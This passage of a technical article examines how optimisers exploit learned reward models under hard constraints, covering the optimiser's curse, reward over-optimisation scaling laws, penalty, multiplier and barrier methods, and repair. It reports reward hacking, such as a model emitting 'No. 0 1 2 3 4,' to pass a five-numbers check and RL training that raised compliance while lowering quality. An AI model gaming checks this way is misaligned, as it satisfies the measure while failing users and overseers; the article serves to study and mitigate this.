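# Handling hard constraints when optimising against learned reward models

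## Why feasibility and exploitation are separate problems

A learned reward model is a statistical model fitted to data or human judgements so that its score can stand in for a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure. Language model developers use reward models to score candidate replies, and protein engineers use them to predict how strongly a candidate molecule will bind to its target. An optimiser then searches for outputs with a high score. It may be a training procedure, an evolutionary search, or a program that draws many candidates and keeps the best one. Many applications also impose hard constraints, which are rules that every output must meet, whatever its score.

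An optimiser searching against a learned reward model may return an output that violates a hard constraint, or one that satisfies every constraint but scores highly because of an error in the model. Methods that prevent constraint violations often do not correct the model's errors, and some give the optimiser more chances to find them.

### A protein and a reply

To measure how well a new antibody binds, an engineer must first get living cells to produce it, which biologists call expression. *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues, 2024) notes that proteins made of random amino acids do not fold into a well-defined structure and cannot be purified, so the laboratory learns nothing about binding. Nobody has a formula that determines from the sequence alone whether cells will express a protein; researchers have only databases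 of proteins that do express. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) adds that even a minor violation of stability or solubility can make a candidate impossible to synthesise, purify and test.

The other case comes from language models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests from IFBench, a benchmark that *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced. Each request carries an extra rule that a short program can check. One rule required exactly five numbers in the reply. Without the rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 on average on a scale from 1 to 10. With the rule, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program accepted that reply, and the judges gave it 2.00.

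The same thing happens on a larger scale when developers train on the program's result alone. Across five configurations of small models, Yoon and colleagues found that such training raised the constraint score from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100 and lowered the average quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell because the reward code measured only compliance. The code was exact and involved no learned model, so a wrong prediction cannot explain the fall.

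### The formal problem

The true objective t(x) is the value that the designers want to maximise, such as binding strength or the usefulness of a reply. The learned reward model's score, p(x), is a proxy for t. The feasible set F contains all outputs that meet every hard constraint. A checker is a procedure that decides whether an output belongs to F. It may be exact code, as with the five numbers, or a learned model, as any quick test for protein expression would have to be.

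The designers want the output in F with the highest t(x). They cannot evaluate t cheaply, so they solve a substitute problem:

maximise p(x) over all x in F.

The difficulty of staying inside F depends on the feasible fraction, the probability that an output drawn from the unoptimised generator is feasible. Stanton and colleagues built an artificial version of the protein problem in which certain letters may never follow certain others. With an alphabet of v letters and sequences of even length L, a single forbidden pair makes at least 1 − (1 − 1/v²)^(L/2) of all uniformly random sequences infeasible. For 20 letters, the number of standard amino acids, and a length of 256, that is 27%. If the rules forbid 40 of the 400 possible pairs, fewer than one random sequence in 700,000 is feasible by the same argument. Evolutionary search starts from feasible sequences and does better, but when the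 team raised the mutation and recombination rates so that the search reached further at each step, most of the candidates it evaluated were infeasible. The objective in these tests was a known formula, so the results reflect the difficulty of feasibility without any proxy error.

Now suppose the opposite: a perfect checker confines the search to F at no cost, and only the proxy is imperfect. Let b be the feasible output with the highest true value and c the feasible output with the highest proxy score. Because p(c) is at least as large as p(b), the loss from choosing c obeys

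t(b) − t(c) ≤ [t(b) − p(b)] + [p(c) − t(c)].

The bracket with b is how much the proxy underrates the best output, and the bracket with c is how much it overrates the chosen one. Both outputs are feasible, so a perfect feasibility checker shrinks neither bracket. Exploitation, also called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, occurs when p(c) − t(c) is large, meaning the search has reached an output whose proxy score is high because the proxy is wrong there.

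### The optimiser's curse

Part of the overestimate p(c) − t(c) comes from selection alone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision-maker who picks the alternative with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be one that erred upwards.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this by comparing the chosen alternative with the truly best one. The chosen alternative's true value is no higher than the best alternative's, and its estimate is no lower. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best alternative is. If the estimator is unbiased, the best alternative's overestimate is zero on average, so the chosen alternative's average overestimate is zero or more.

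In Smith and Winkler's basic example, several alternatives are equally good, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high with three alternatives, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. This overestimate shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because the best alternative then has the highest estimate more often. It also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. A learned model probably makes similar errors on similar outputs, so the overestimate from a thousand near-copies should be much smaller than from a thousand outputs with independent errors.

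Because of the curse, improving feasibility alone can make the proxy overestimate the selected candidate by more. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 candidates, one in a thousand is feasible, the feasible ones are equally good, and the proxy's errors are independent. A filter leaves about ten candidates, and the proxy overestimates the highest-scoring one by about 1.5 standard deviations of its error. If a better generator makes all 10,000 feasible, the overestimate rises to about 3.9 standard deviations. In practice the larger pool would also contain better candidates, so the improvement may still be worth having, even though the proxy's score for the selected candidate is less reliable.

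Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that neither an accurate model nor a second model for the final evaluation removes the problem. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The estimated gains were still around 60% under a standard method that learns a model from past data, optimises assignments against it and evaluates them with model predictions. Their theoretical examples show that the false gain can persist even when the model is accurate and well calibrated, the historical assignments were random, the model family contains the truth, and learning and evaluation use separate halves of the data.

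The reason is that the errors in these examples include bias as well as noise. Regularisation, the standard protection against overfitting, pulls predictions towards zero where data are thin. The resulting bias is small on the historical data but can be large on the unusual choices that an optimiser tends to select, and the predictions of two models with the same bias will agree.

### Search beyond the data

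A search that moves step by step makes this worse, because it can travel. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review the field that optimises designs from a fixed dataset, with no new measurements. The basic recipe has two stages. An engineer fits a neural network p to N pairs of designs and measured values by minimising the average squared error. The engineer then starts from a design and repeatedly moves it in the direction in which p rises fastest:

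x(next) = x + η × (gradient of p at x),

where η is the step size. Nothing in this update marks where the data end. Stanton and colleagues observe that blind optimisation of fitted models often turns up an abundance of spurious optima, which are easy to find and useless for the actual problem.

A proxy's good average accuracy does not guarantee that optimising it will give a good solution. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an impossibility result for maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets that together cover as many elements as possible. A greedy algorithm with access to the objective achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best value. A learner can also use examples to predict the objective well on most inputs. Yet no algorithm given only a polynomial number of examples can guarantee any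 constant fraction of the best value, because the examples determine nearly everything except the few details on which the optimum depends. Qian and colleagues prove that, for several classes of problem, it is enough for the proxy to be accurate along the path the optimiser takes.

That is a weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, but data cannot always meet it. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) identify the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error. They conclude that when these designs lie far enough from the data, no method that uses only the fixed dataset can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation.

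### The 2022 over-optimisation experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made exploitation measurable in language models by tracking the true objective as an optimiser pushed the proxy higher. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the team at OpenAI replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores served as the true objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, with the higher-scoring reply always marked as preferred. The team then trained smaller proxies, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels.

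The team then optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself, using the proxy score as the reward. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from the initial one. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed two simple curves:

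best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α governs the early gain and β the later decline, and both constants depend on the proxy and the method. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still predicted the results well. Larger proxies and more data reduced the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

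Both mechanisms described above contribute to the rise and fall. If a proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain: Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, that share is half. Such noise reduces the expected true gain but never makes it negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the departure from the training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy may score every longer answer higher, even when the extra length no longer helps.

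No hard constraint figured in the experiment. Every reply was admissible, and exploitation appeared all the same.

The authors acknowledge that the gold model is not a person, so their results leave out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. They also note that gold and proxy models may resemble each other more than a proxy resembles a human. The main results come from a single setting, and the authors considered the language models involved too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

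Later work found that poor data coverage can also explain over-optimisation. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduced the problem with just three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2 but only one of option 1 with option 3. Under the usual model of noisy preferences, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring option 3. When it does, standard training pushes the estimated reward of option 3 above that of option 1 without limit, and the optimiser chooses option 3 despite its true reward of 0. Chen and colleagues also found over-optimisation in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

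### Three places where the proxy can be wrong

Under hard constraints, how to handle a proxy's errors depends on whether they lie outside the feasible set, near its boundary, or well inside it.

A protein proxy has usually been trained on no data from outside the feasible set. Binding can be measured only for proteins that a cell has expressed, so every training example is feasible. The training loss is a sum over those examples, so changing a fitted model's predictions for infeasible sequences leaves the loss unchanged. Those predictions are whatever the network's architecture, random starting point and regularisation produce. They may be low or absurdly high, and an optimiser that can reach infeasible sequences will move towards the high ones. The predictions also have no true value to approximate, since a protein that does not exist has no binding strength. Stanton and colleagues reflect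 this in their test functions by assigning minus infinity to every infeasible sequence.

With text, by contrast, a reward model can accurately score a reply that contains six numbers. That reply may be the best answer anyone could give, but it is still inadmissible because it breaks the rule. A reply can therefore be infeasible without any proxy error, and a more accurate reward model would only steer the optimiser more reliably towards breaking the rule.

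Near the boundary, the proxy has data only on the feasible side. Suppose that some chemical feature strengthens binding but that too much of it prevents expression. The data show a rising trend that stops where expression stops. Nothing in the data would make a smooth model bend the trend at that point, and the model is least reliable for the feasible designs closest to the boundary, which have few measured neighbours. Real landscapes can also change abruptly. Kim and colleagues point out that changing one amino acid can dramatically shift a protein's properties. This part of the argument is geometric and does not rest on measured boundary errors, but it matters in practice because a method that moves an infeasible output to the nearest feasible design will often place it at the boundary.

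Well inside the feasible set, the reward model's errors come from the optimiser's curse and sparse data. Far more proteins can be expressed than have been measured for binding to any given target, so a search can stay feasible throughout and still move far from the data.

A perfect checker on the final output rejects anything outside the feasible set F, but the reward model's errors outside F can still affect the search. If the optimiser passes through infeasible outputs, their arbitrary scores steer it while it is outside F and influence where it re-enters.

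### A worked example

The table shows how several methods handle four invented candidates. A and B are feasible. C violates a constraint by 1 unit and D by 3. C′ and D′ are C and D after repair, which turns an infeasible output into a feasible one.

| Candidate | Violation | Proxy | True value | Proxy − 2 × violation | Proxy − 4 × violation | Assumed error margin | Proxy − margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
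| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 12 | none | 10 | 8 | – | – |
| D | 3 | 20 | none | 14 | 8 | – | – |
| C′ | 0 | 7 | 6 | – | – | 1 | 6 |
| D′ | 0 | 10 | 1 | – | – | 7 | 3 |

If the constraint is ignored, D wins with a score of 20. A penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the violation. At a weight of 2, D still wins with 14. At a weight of 4, C and D both drop to 8 and B wins with 9. B is feasible, but its true value is only 2, and A was available with a true value of 5. Increasing the weight further doesn't help, because any weight above 11/3 selects B, which has no violation to penalise.

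Repair replaces C with C′ and D with D′, so all four candidates in the pool are now feasible. The pool also contains a better output than before, C′, with a true value of 6. But the proxy selects D′, which has a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 1, so repair has led to a worse choice than B.

Subtracting a margin for the proxy's possible error from each score changes the outcome. The four feasible candidates then score 5 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C′ and 3 for D′, so C′ is selected. Repair still helped, because with the same margins and only A and B to choose from, A would have been selected, which is worth one unit less.

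Whoever wrote the example chose these margins while able to see the true values, and nobody estimated them. The margins do not have to be exact. The margin for B is 6 although the proxy overrates B by 7, and the margin for D′ is 7 although the overestimate is 9. But they have to differ between candidates in roughly the right way. A uniform margin of 4 would lower every score equally and leave D′ in front, and a margin above 2 for C′ would put A first. The hard part of setting margins is knowing where the proxy is unreliable without access to the true objective, and a constraint checker gives the designer no information about that.

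## Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

In the table of invented candidates, raising the penalty weight from 2 to 4 made a feasible candidate win. A reader could work out the necessary weight because the table listed every candidate and its score. In a real search, the designer must choose the weight, or a rule for adjusting it, before knowing what the optimiser will find.

### Measuring a violation

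Most penalty methods need a number for how badly an output breaks the rules. If the constraints have the form gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0, the usual total violation is

v(x) = Σ max(0, gᵢ(x)) + Σ |hⱼ(x)|,

which is zero for every feasible output. Under the rule that a reply must contain exactly five numbers, a reply with eight has a violation of 3. A fixed linear penalty then replaces the proxy score p(x) with p(x) − w·v(x), where w is the weight. Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, used a weight of 2.5 and first normalised the constraints, since otherwise the one with the largest units would dominate the sum.

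A penalty is exact if the output that maximises the penalised score is also the best feasible output. Let p* be the highest proxy score in the feasible set F. A linear penalty is exact if, for every infeasible x,

w > [p(x) − p*] / v(x).

The weight must exceed the largest gain in proxy score per unit of violation anywhere outside F. When the violation is a count, every infeasible output has a violation of at least 1, so for scores between 1 and 10 any weight above 9 is enough. If violations can be arbitrarily small and the proxy score jumps upwards at the boundary, no finite weight is exact.

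### Rejection and ranking

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by giving every infeasible output the worst possible score. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this the death penalty. It needs only a yes or no from the checker, and the proxy's scores outside F have no effect on the search.

Giving every infeasible output the same score works poorly when feasible outputs are rare. In the artificial protein problem with 40 forbidden letter pairs, a starting population of 1,000 random sequences has at most about a 0.14% chance of containing a feasible one. If it contains none, all 1,000 sequences receive the same score, and an evolutionary search can only select among them at random. Reinforcement learning that compares each output's reward with the batch average also gets no signal, because every difference is zero.

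When every candidate in a population violates the constraint, subtracting the same finite penalty from each leaves their ranking unchanged, so the proxy score alone decides which ones survive. A protein proxy's scores for infeasible candidates are arbitrary, so the search drifts in an arbitrary direction while those scores rise.

Feasible-first ranking, which Ameca-Alducin and colleagues credit to Deb, compares candidates in pairs. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one. If both are feasible, the one with the higher score wins, and if both are infeasible, the one with the smaller total violation wins. In the protein problem, a random 256-letter sequence contains about 25 forbidden pairs on average, and a mutation that removes one of them counts as an improvement under this ranking. The search can therefore make progress before it finds a feasible sequence. The proxy is used only to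 compare two feasible candidates.

Feasible-first ranking works only if the violation is measured by degree. A test of whether cells express a protein may return only yes or no. Every infeasible candidate then has the same violation, and the ranking gives no more guidance than the death penalty.

Bagheri, Konen and colleagues (2015), in *Solving the G-problems in less than 500 iterations*, warn that feasible-first methods may use too little information from infeasible candidates and get stuck in local optima, for instance when an infeasible gap separates the search from a better feasible region. The ε-constrained method addresses this by treating any violation up to a tolerance ε as zero. Setting ε to zero restores the feasible-first priority, and an infinite ε ignores the constraints.

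The other relaxation is stochastic ranking, which Runarsson and Yao introduced in *Stochastic ranking for constrained evolutionary optimization* (2000). The procedure makes repeated passes through the population and compares neighbouring candidates. If both are feasible, the one with the higher score moves ahead. If either is infeasible, the procedure compares their scores with probability P_f and their constraint violations otherwise. It stops when a pass produces no swap. On 13 benchmark problems, Runarsson and Yao found that a suitable ranking improved the search significantly without a specialised way of generating new candidates.

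Their later chapter, *Constrained evolutionary optimization*, concludes that choosing a penalty function in evolutionary search amounts to choosing a selection scheme. Of the invented candidates, for example, B scores 9 with no violation and C scores 12 with a violation of 1, so C ranks higher if the penalty weight is below 3 and B does if it is above 3. If selection uses only the ranking, the weight affects this pair only by determining which candidate ranks higher.

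Ameca-Alducin and colleagues compared the four methods on 14 test problems whose objectives or constraints could change during the search. Feasible-first ranking and the ε-constrained method had the lowest average error. On one problem, the error was about 0.2 with feasible-first ranking and 2.3 with the fixed penalty. But the fixed penalty most often came within 0.0001 of the optimum, and stochastic ranking needed the fewest evaluations when it succeeded. All the objectives were known formulas, so the comparison could not test for exploitation of a learned model's errors.

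The two relaxations have a further drawback with a learned proxy. Stochastic ranking sometimes promotes an infeasible candidate because of its proxy score, which may be meaningless outside the feasible region. According to Bagheri and colleagues, it also usually requires 300,000 evaluations or more. A learned proxy takes little enough compute to query that often, but each query is another chance to find an output that the proxy overrates.

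### How large the weight must be

In the simplest example, the task is to maximise x over the interval from 0 to 2, subject to x ≤ 1. If the proxy is correct, p(x) = x and the answer is 1.

Suppose the score is x and the constraint is x ≤ 1. With a linear penalty of weight w, the penalised score beyond the limit is x − w(x − 1), which has slope 1 − w. Any weight above 1 makes this slope negative, so the maximum is exactly at x = 1. A quadratic penalty subtracts w(x − 1)² instead. This penalty is almost flat near the limit, so a small violation adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts, and the maximum moves to x = 1 + 1/(2w). With a weight of 10, the optimiser overshoots the limit by 0.05. The overshoot is inversely proportional to the weight, so no finite weight removes it.

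Suppose the data stop at x = 1 and the proxy wrongly rises with slope 5 beyond that point. The linear weight must now exceed 5. A weight of 2, which was ample before, leaves a net slope of 3 and sends the optimiser to the far end of the range. The quadratic penalty with weight 10 now overshoots by 5/20 = 0.25. Tightening the limit in advance doesn't solve this. A designer who expects an overshoot of 0.05 might start the quadratic penalty at 0.95, but with the steeper proxy the optimiser would still end up at 1.2.

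The safe weight therefore depends on how steeply the proxy rises outside F, where designers often have no data. Testing on feasible examples would not reveal whether the slope there is 1, 5 or 50.

A logarithmic barrier keeps the optimiser inside the feasible set by adding a term to the score that falls towards minus infinity near the limit. If the score is x and the constraint is x ≤ 1, the term is μ log(1 − x), where μ is a small positive number. The maximum is then at 1 − μ, so with μ = 0.1 the optimiser stops at 0.9, which leaves a margin but misses some of the attainable score. The method requires a measure of the distance to the limit and a starting point strictly below it, because the logarithm is undefined at or beyond the limit.

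Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, use a relaxed barrier that can also start from outside. For a constraint value z, which should be at most zero, the amount to subtract is

B(z) = −μ log(−z) if z ≤ −μ²

B(z) = z/μ + μ − μ log(μ²) if z > −μ².

The second line is linear with slope 1/μ, so outside F the relaxed barrier acts as a linear penalty with weight 1/μ, and the same condition on the proxy's slope applies. With μ = 0.1, the weight is 10, which is enough to outweigh a false slope of 5 but not one of 20.

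The table gives the value of x at which each method ends up.

| Method | Proxy slope 1 throughout | Proxy slope 5 beyond x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 2 |
| Linear, weight 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Linear, weight 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic, weight 10 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Relaxed barrier, μ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Death penalty or feasible-first | 1 | 1 |

Only the methods in the last row would still end at the correct answer, 1, however steep the false slope became.

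In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite a program and an evaluator scores each new version. *Reward hacking prevention*, a page in Google Cloud's user documentation for the system, lists "constraint penalty ignoring" as a risk. When a penalty enters the objective as a weighted term, the system may get a higher total by breaking the constraint. The page advises users to increase the weight substantially and, if the behaviour persists, to state in the problem description that violating solutions are invalid regardless of score. The second remedy needs a generator that reads instructions, so it has no counterpart in gradient ascent. For forbidden operations in the code, the page recommends a check that returns no score at all, which is a death penalty.

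### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts as it goes. For a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, the procedure works with the combined score p(x) − λg(x) and alternates two updates:

x ← x + η × (gradient of p(x) − λg(x))

λ ← max(0, λ + κ × g(x)),

where η and κ are step sizes. The multiplier λ usually starts at zero. It grows while the output violates the constraint and shrinks while there is room to spare. As Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out, setting κ to zero turns the method back into a fixed penalty.

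The update needs a signed measure of the constraint, including how much slack remains, but it doesn't require guessing the proxy's slope. If the proxy is steeper than expected, the violation persists and λ keeps rising. However, λ rises only after the optimiser has violated the constraint, which matters if each infeasible trial costs money or does harm.

Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the constraint cannot be satisfied. It may also mean that the search has found nothing feasible. If the checker returns only yes or no and every sample in the batch violates the constraint, λ rises at every step, but the batch provides no information about which changes would lead towards F.

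The alternating updates can also fail to converge. In the one-variable example with a correct proxy, the combined score is x − λ(x − 1), and the solution is x = 1 with λ = 1. If x starts at 1.5 and λ at 1, with a step size of 0.1 for both and each update computed from the previous values, x falls to 0.4 after about 31 steps. By step 63 it has risen to nearly 1.7, further from the solution than at the start. Its average over those 63 steps is almost exactly 1.

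Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, analyse this rotation in a general form. They explain that it matters for language models because standard theory guarantees that the average over all training steps converges, whereas developers deploy the model from the last step. To damp the rotation, they compute a predicted policy and a predicted multiplier at each step, then use these predictions to make the actual updates.

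Li and colleagues prove that the policy from the last step converges to the optimum under three assumptions. Some policy must satisfy every constraint with some margin, all rewards must be bounded, and the initial model must give every possible reply a probability above some positive minimum. The proof also assumes that the policy's probabilities can be chosen freely. For a neural network, they show convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent. The optimum is defined by the learned reward models, so the theorem does not address whether the policy exploits errors in those models.

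### Constraints on the average

In language-model training, the multiplier update usually uses a constraint score averaged over many replies. Suppose 90% of replies score −1 and 10% score +5, where any score above zero is a violation. The average is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, so the constraint on the average is satisfied and the update lowers the multiplier, although one reply in ten breaks the rule.

Dhillon and colleagues distinguish three kinds of requirement. An average constraint limits the mean, as here. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, so a limit of 5% would reject the model in the example. A uniform constraint, or hard constraint, applies to every reply. A trainer can turn a chance constraint into an average one by setting the cost to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Dhillon and colleagues consider uniform constraints difficult to achieve in practice and use average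 constraints, as do Li and colleagues.

A rectified penalty, which applies only to violations, can close the gap only if costs are rectified before they are averaged. In the example, max(0, average cost) is zero, so no penalty applies, but the average of max(0, cost) is 0.5, because the good replies can no longer offset the bad ones. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) rectify the average cost in training and state that this enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample. They argue that enforcing the limit on every reply would make the optimisation brittle.

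Even a penalty on every violating reply leaves some violations in place. Developers normally also penalise the model for moving away from its initial version, by β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Li and colleagues show in closed form that the best policy for this kind of objective multiplies the initial model's probability for each reply by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A finite penalty therefore cannot bring the probability of a violating reply down to zero.

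The formula also shows how the necessary penalty grows as fewer violations are allowed. Suppose that 1% of the initial model's replies are feasible and that the proxy rates all replies equally. To make 99% of replies feasible, the penalty for a violation must be about 9.2β. To reduce violations to one in a million replies, it must be about 18.4β. If the proxy overrates every infeasible reply by some amount, the penalty must increase by the same amount.

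### Log barriers in language models

Dhillon and colleagues applied the relaxed barrier to LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it to follow instructions by imitating a large set of conversations, and imposed minimum average rewards as constraints. In their method the barrier determines the multiplier directly. With k constraints and a current constraint value C, which is negative when there is slack, the implied multiplier is

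λ = μ / (k × max(−C, μ²)).

For a single constraint and μ = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.02 when the slack is 0.5 and 100 when the constraint is at its limit. The method shrinks μ gradually over training because starting with a very small value makes the optimisation unstable. The authors acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed for a model of this kind.

One experiment constrained the average reply length, which a program can count. A model required to average 75 to 87.5 tokens averaged 82.9, and every other model's average also fell within its required range. The fit to the training task was almost unchanged. Many individual replies could still have fallen outside the range, so this result provides little evidence about enforcing a hard limit on the length of each reply.

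The other experiment used two reward models learned from human preferences, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and compared the barrier method with ordinary Lagrange multipliers. Both methods met the constraints. The barrier models had an average task loss between 0.804 and 0.820, and the multiplier models had 0.822 or more because they exceeded the required rewards at the expense of the task. At the same thresholds, the difference was only 0.004 to 0.008, against a standard deviation of about 0.3. The team also reported that learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, which may matter more to practitioners than the small difference in loss.

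In this experiment, the learned reward models were part of the constraints, and the objective was the ordinary training loss. An error in a reward model could therefore let a language model pass the threshold without being helpful or harmless. The evaluation used the reward scores to check whether the constraints were met, so it could not detect such a case.

### The dispute over fixed penalties

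Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed weights are often the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable. They criticise the weighted sum p(x) − c·g(x), where c is constant and g contributes even when the constraint holds, so the sum rewards extra slack as well as penalising violations.

There may be no penalty coefficient that gives the right answer. One example is minimising cos(x) between 0 and π/2 subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, where the solution is x = arcsin(ε). With c below 1, minimising the weighted sum cos(x) + c sin(x) gives x = π/2, which is infeasible. With c above 1, it gives x = 0, which is feasible but has the worst possible objective value. At c = 1 the two ends tie. A Lagrange multiplier found the correct solution at all eight values of ε tested, but only with a damped update that responds to the current violation as well as its running total.

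A false slope in a proxy can cause the same problem. In the one-variable example with slope 5 beyond the limit, the weighted sum p(x) − c(x − 1) is maximised at x = 2 for any c below 3 and at x = 0 for any c above 3. No value of c gives x = 1, but a rectified linear penalty with a weight above 5 does. A rectified penalty also works in the cosine example, where for ε = 0.5 any weight above about 1.74 gives the correct solution.

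The second objection to penalties is that their coefficients are hard to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small image classifier that could keep at most 50% of its parameters, and used bisection to search for a suitable coefficient. It took seven complete training runs to reach 50.5%. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values first as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for a multiplier. No coefficient came within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The closest coefficient gave an average probability of 75% and an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% accuracy for the multiplier. They concede that a finer search might find a good coefficient.

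These experiments are small, the second with only 400 data points, and none involves a learned reward. The tolerance also matters for hard constraints. The final 50.5% exceeds the 50% limit, and an exact checker would reject the successful multiplier runs that ended at 69.93% or 69.96%.

Their third objection is about accountability. A constraint states a level that others can check, but with a penalty, a developer can weaken the requirement by lowering a coefficient and describe the change as routine tuning.

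Pandit and colleagues take the opposite side on multipliers. Their method, CS-RLHF, trains a language model to maximise

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d),

where λ is fixed and d is the permitted average cost. Both the reward model and the cost model, which scores a reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1, are learned. The team's comparison is Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that adjusts a multiplier during training. Pandit and colleagues object that multipliers make training unstable and guarantee safety only on average over training steps.

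Their main theorem is that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ ≥ R/ε, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit. The proof compares these two policies. If the first exceeded the limit by more than ε, the penalty would reduce its total by at least R and make it negative, whereas the second incurs no penalty.

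That last step assumes that the reward of the policy that respects the constraint is not negative, which the stated bound on rewards does not ensure. Without this assumption, the same argument requires λ ≥ 2R/ε. The theorem also concerns the exact optimum, which reinforcement learning on a neural network is not guaranteed to find. The required weight can also be large. With rewards up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. The team chose a moderate weight by experiment, without using R. With λ = 30, one of the values they tested, and rewards up to 15, the theorem would allow an excess of 0.5, half the cost scale.

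A designer who bounds the proxy score by R can work out a sufficient penalty weight in advance, without measuring the slope. This works because the bound holds everywhere, including where the proxy is wrong.

To separate the effect of the penalty from that of their new cost model, Pandit and colleagues trained all four combinations and had people judge the replies.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
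|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe-RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty added 6.3 percentage points of safe replies with the old cost model and 18.3 with the new one, so its benefit depended heavily on the cost model. The prompts came from the team's own evaluation set. A different multiplier step size might also have narrowed the gap.

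The weight still needed tuning. At λ = 30, the cost model placed every reply in the test on the safe side of the threshold, but many replies had low rewards. In theory, a larger weight does not reduce the reward once the policy is within the limit. In training, however, the method estimates the average cost from small batches, so the penalty probably switches on and off by chance, and a large weight makes each correction more severe.

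The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalties on violations from their criticism, and the CS-RLHF penalty is of that kind because it keeps a stated limit d and does not reward slack. The remaining dispute is whether to fix the weight or let training adjust it. A large enough fixed weight works for the one-variable problem and for bounded scores. An adaptive weight is better where nobody can bound the proxy's gain outside F, provided that violations during training are acceptable.

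Neither choice makes the trained model obey the limit in every reply. Pandit and colleagues come closer by applying the penalty to individual candidates after training. The model generates N replies, and the method returns the one with the highest reward after the penalty. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the penalty weight λ is large enough, the chosen reply exceeds the limit by at most ε, under the same assumption about rewards. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen replies safe, against 49 for Safe-RLHF. Discarding every candidate above the limit would give the same guarantee with ε equal to zero, and would not need λ.

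## Repairing infeasible outputs

A designer who discards every infeasible candidate also discards whatever was good about it. A delivery plan that serves 99 of 100 customers by an efficient route breaks the rules, but inserting the missing customer would probably make it a good plan. Repair makes changes of this kind to a finished output, usually in four steps:

1. Run the checker, and leave the output alone if it is feasible.
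2. Otherwise, choose a change that should remove the violation.
3. Run the checker again. If the changed output still fails, try another change or discard it.
4. Compute the proxy score of the changed output and use that score from then on.

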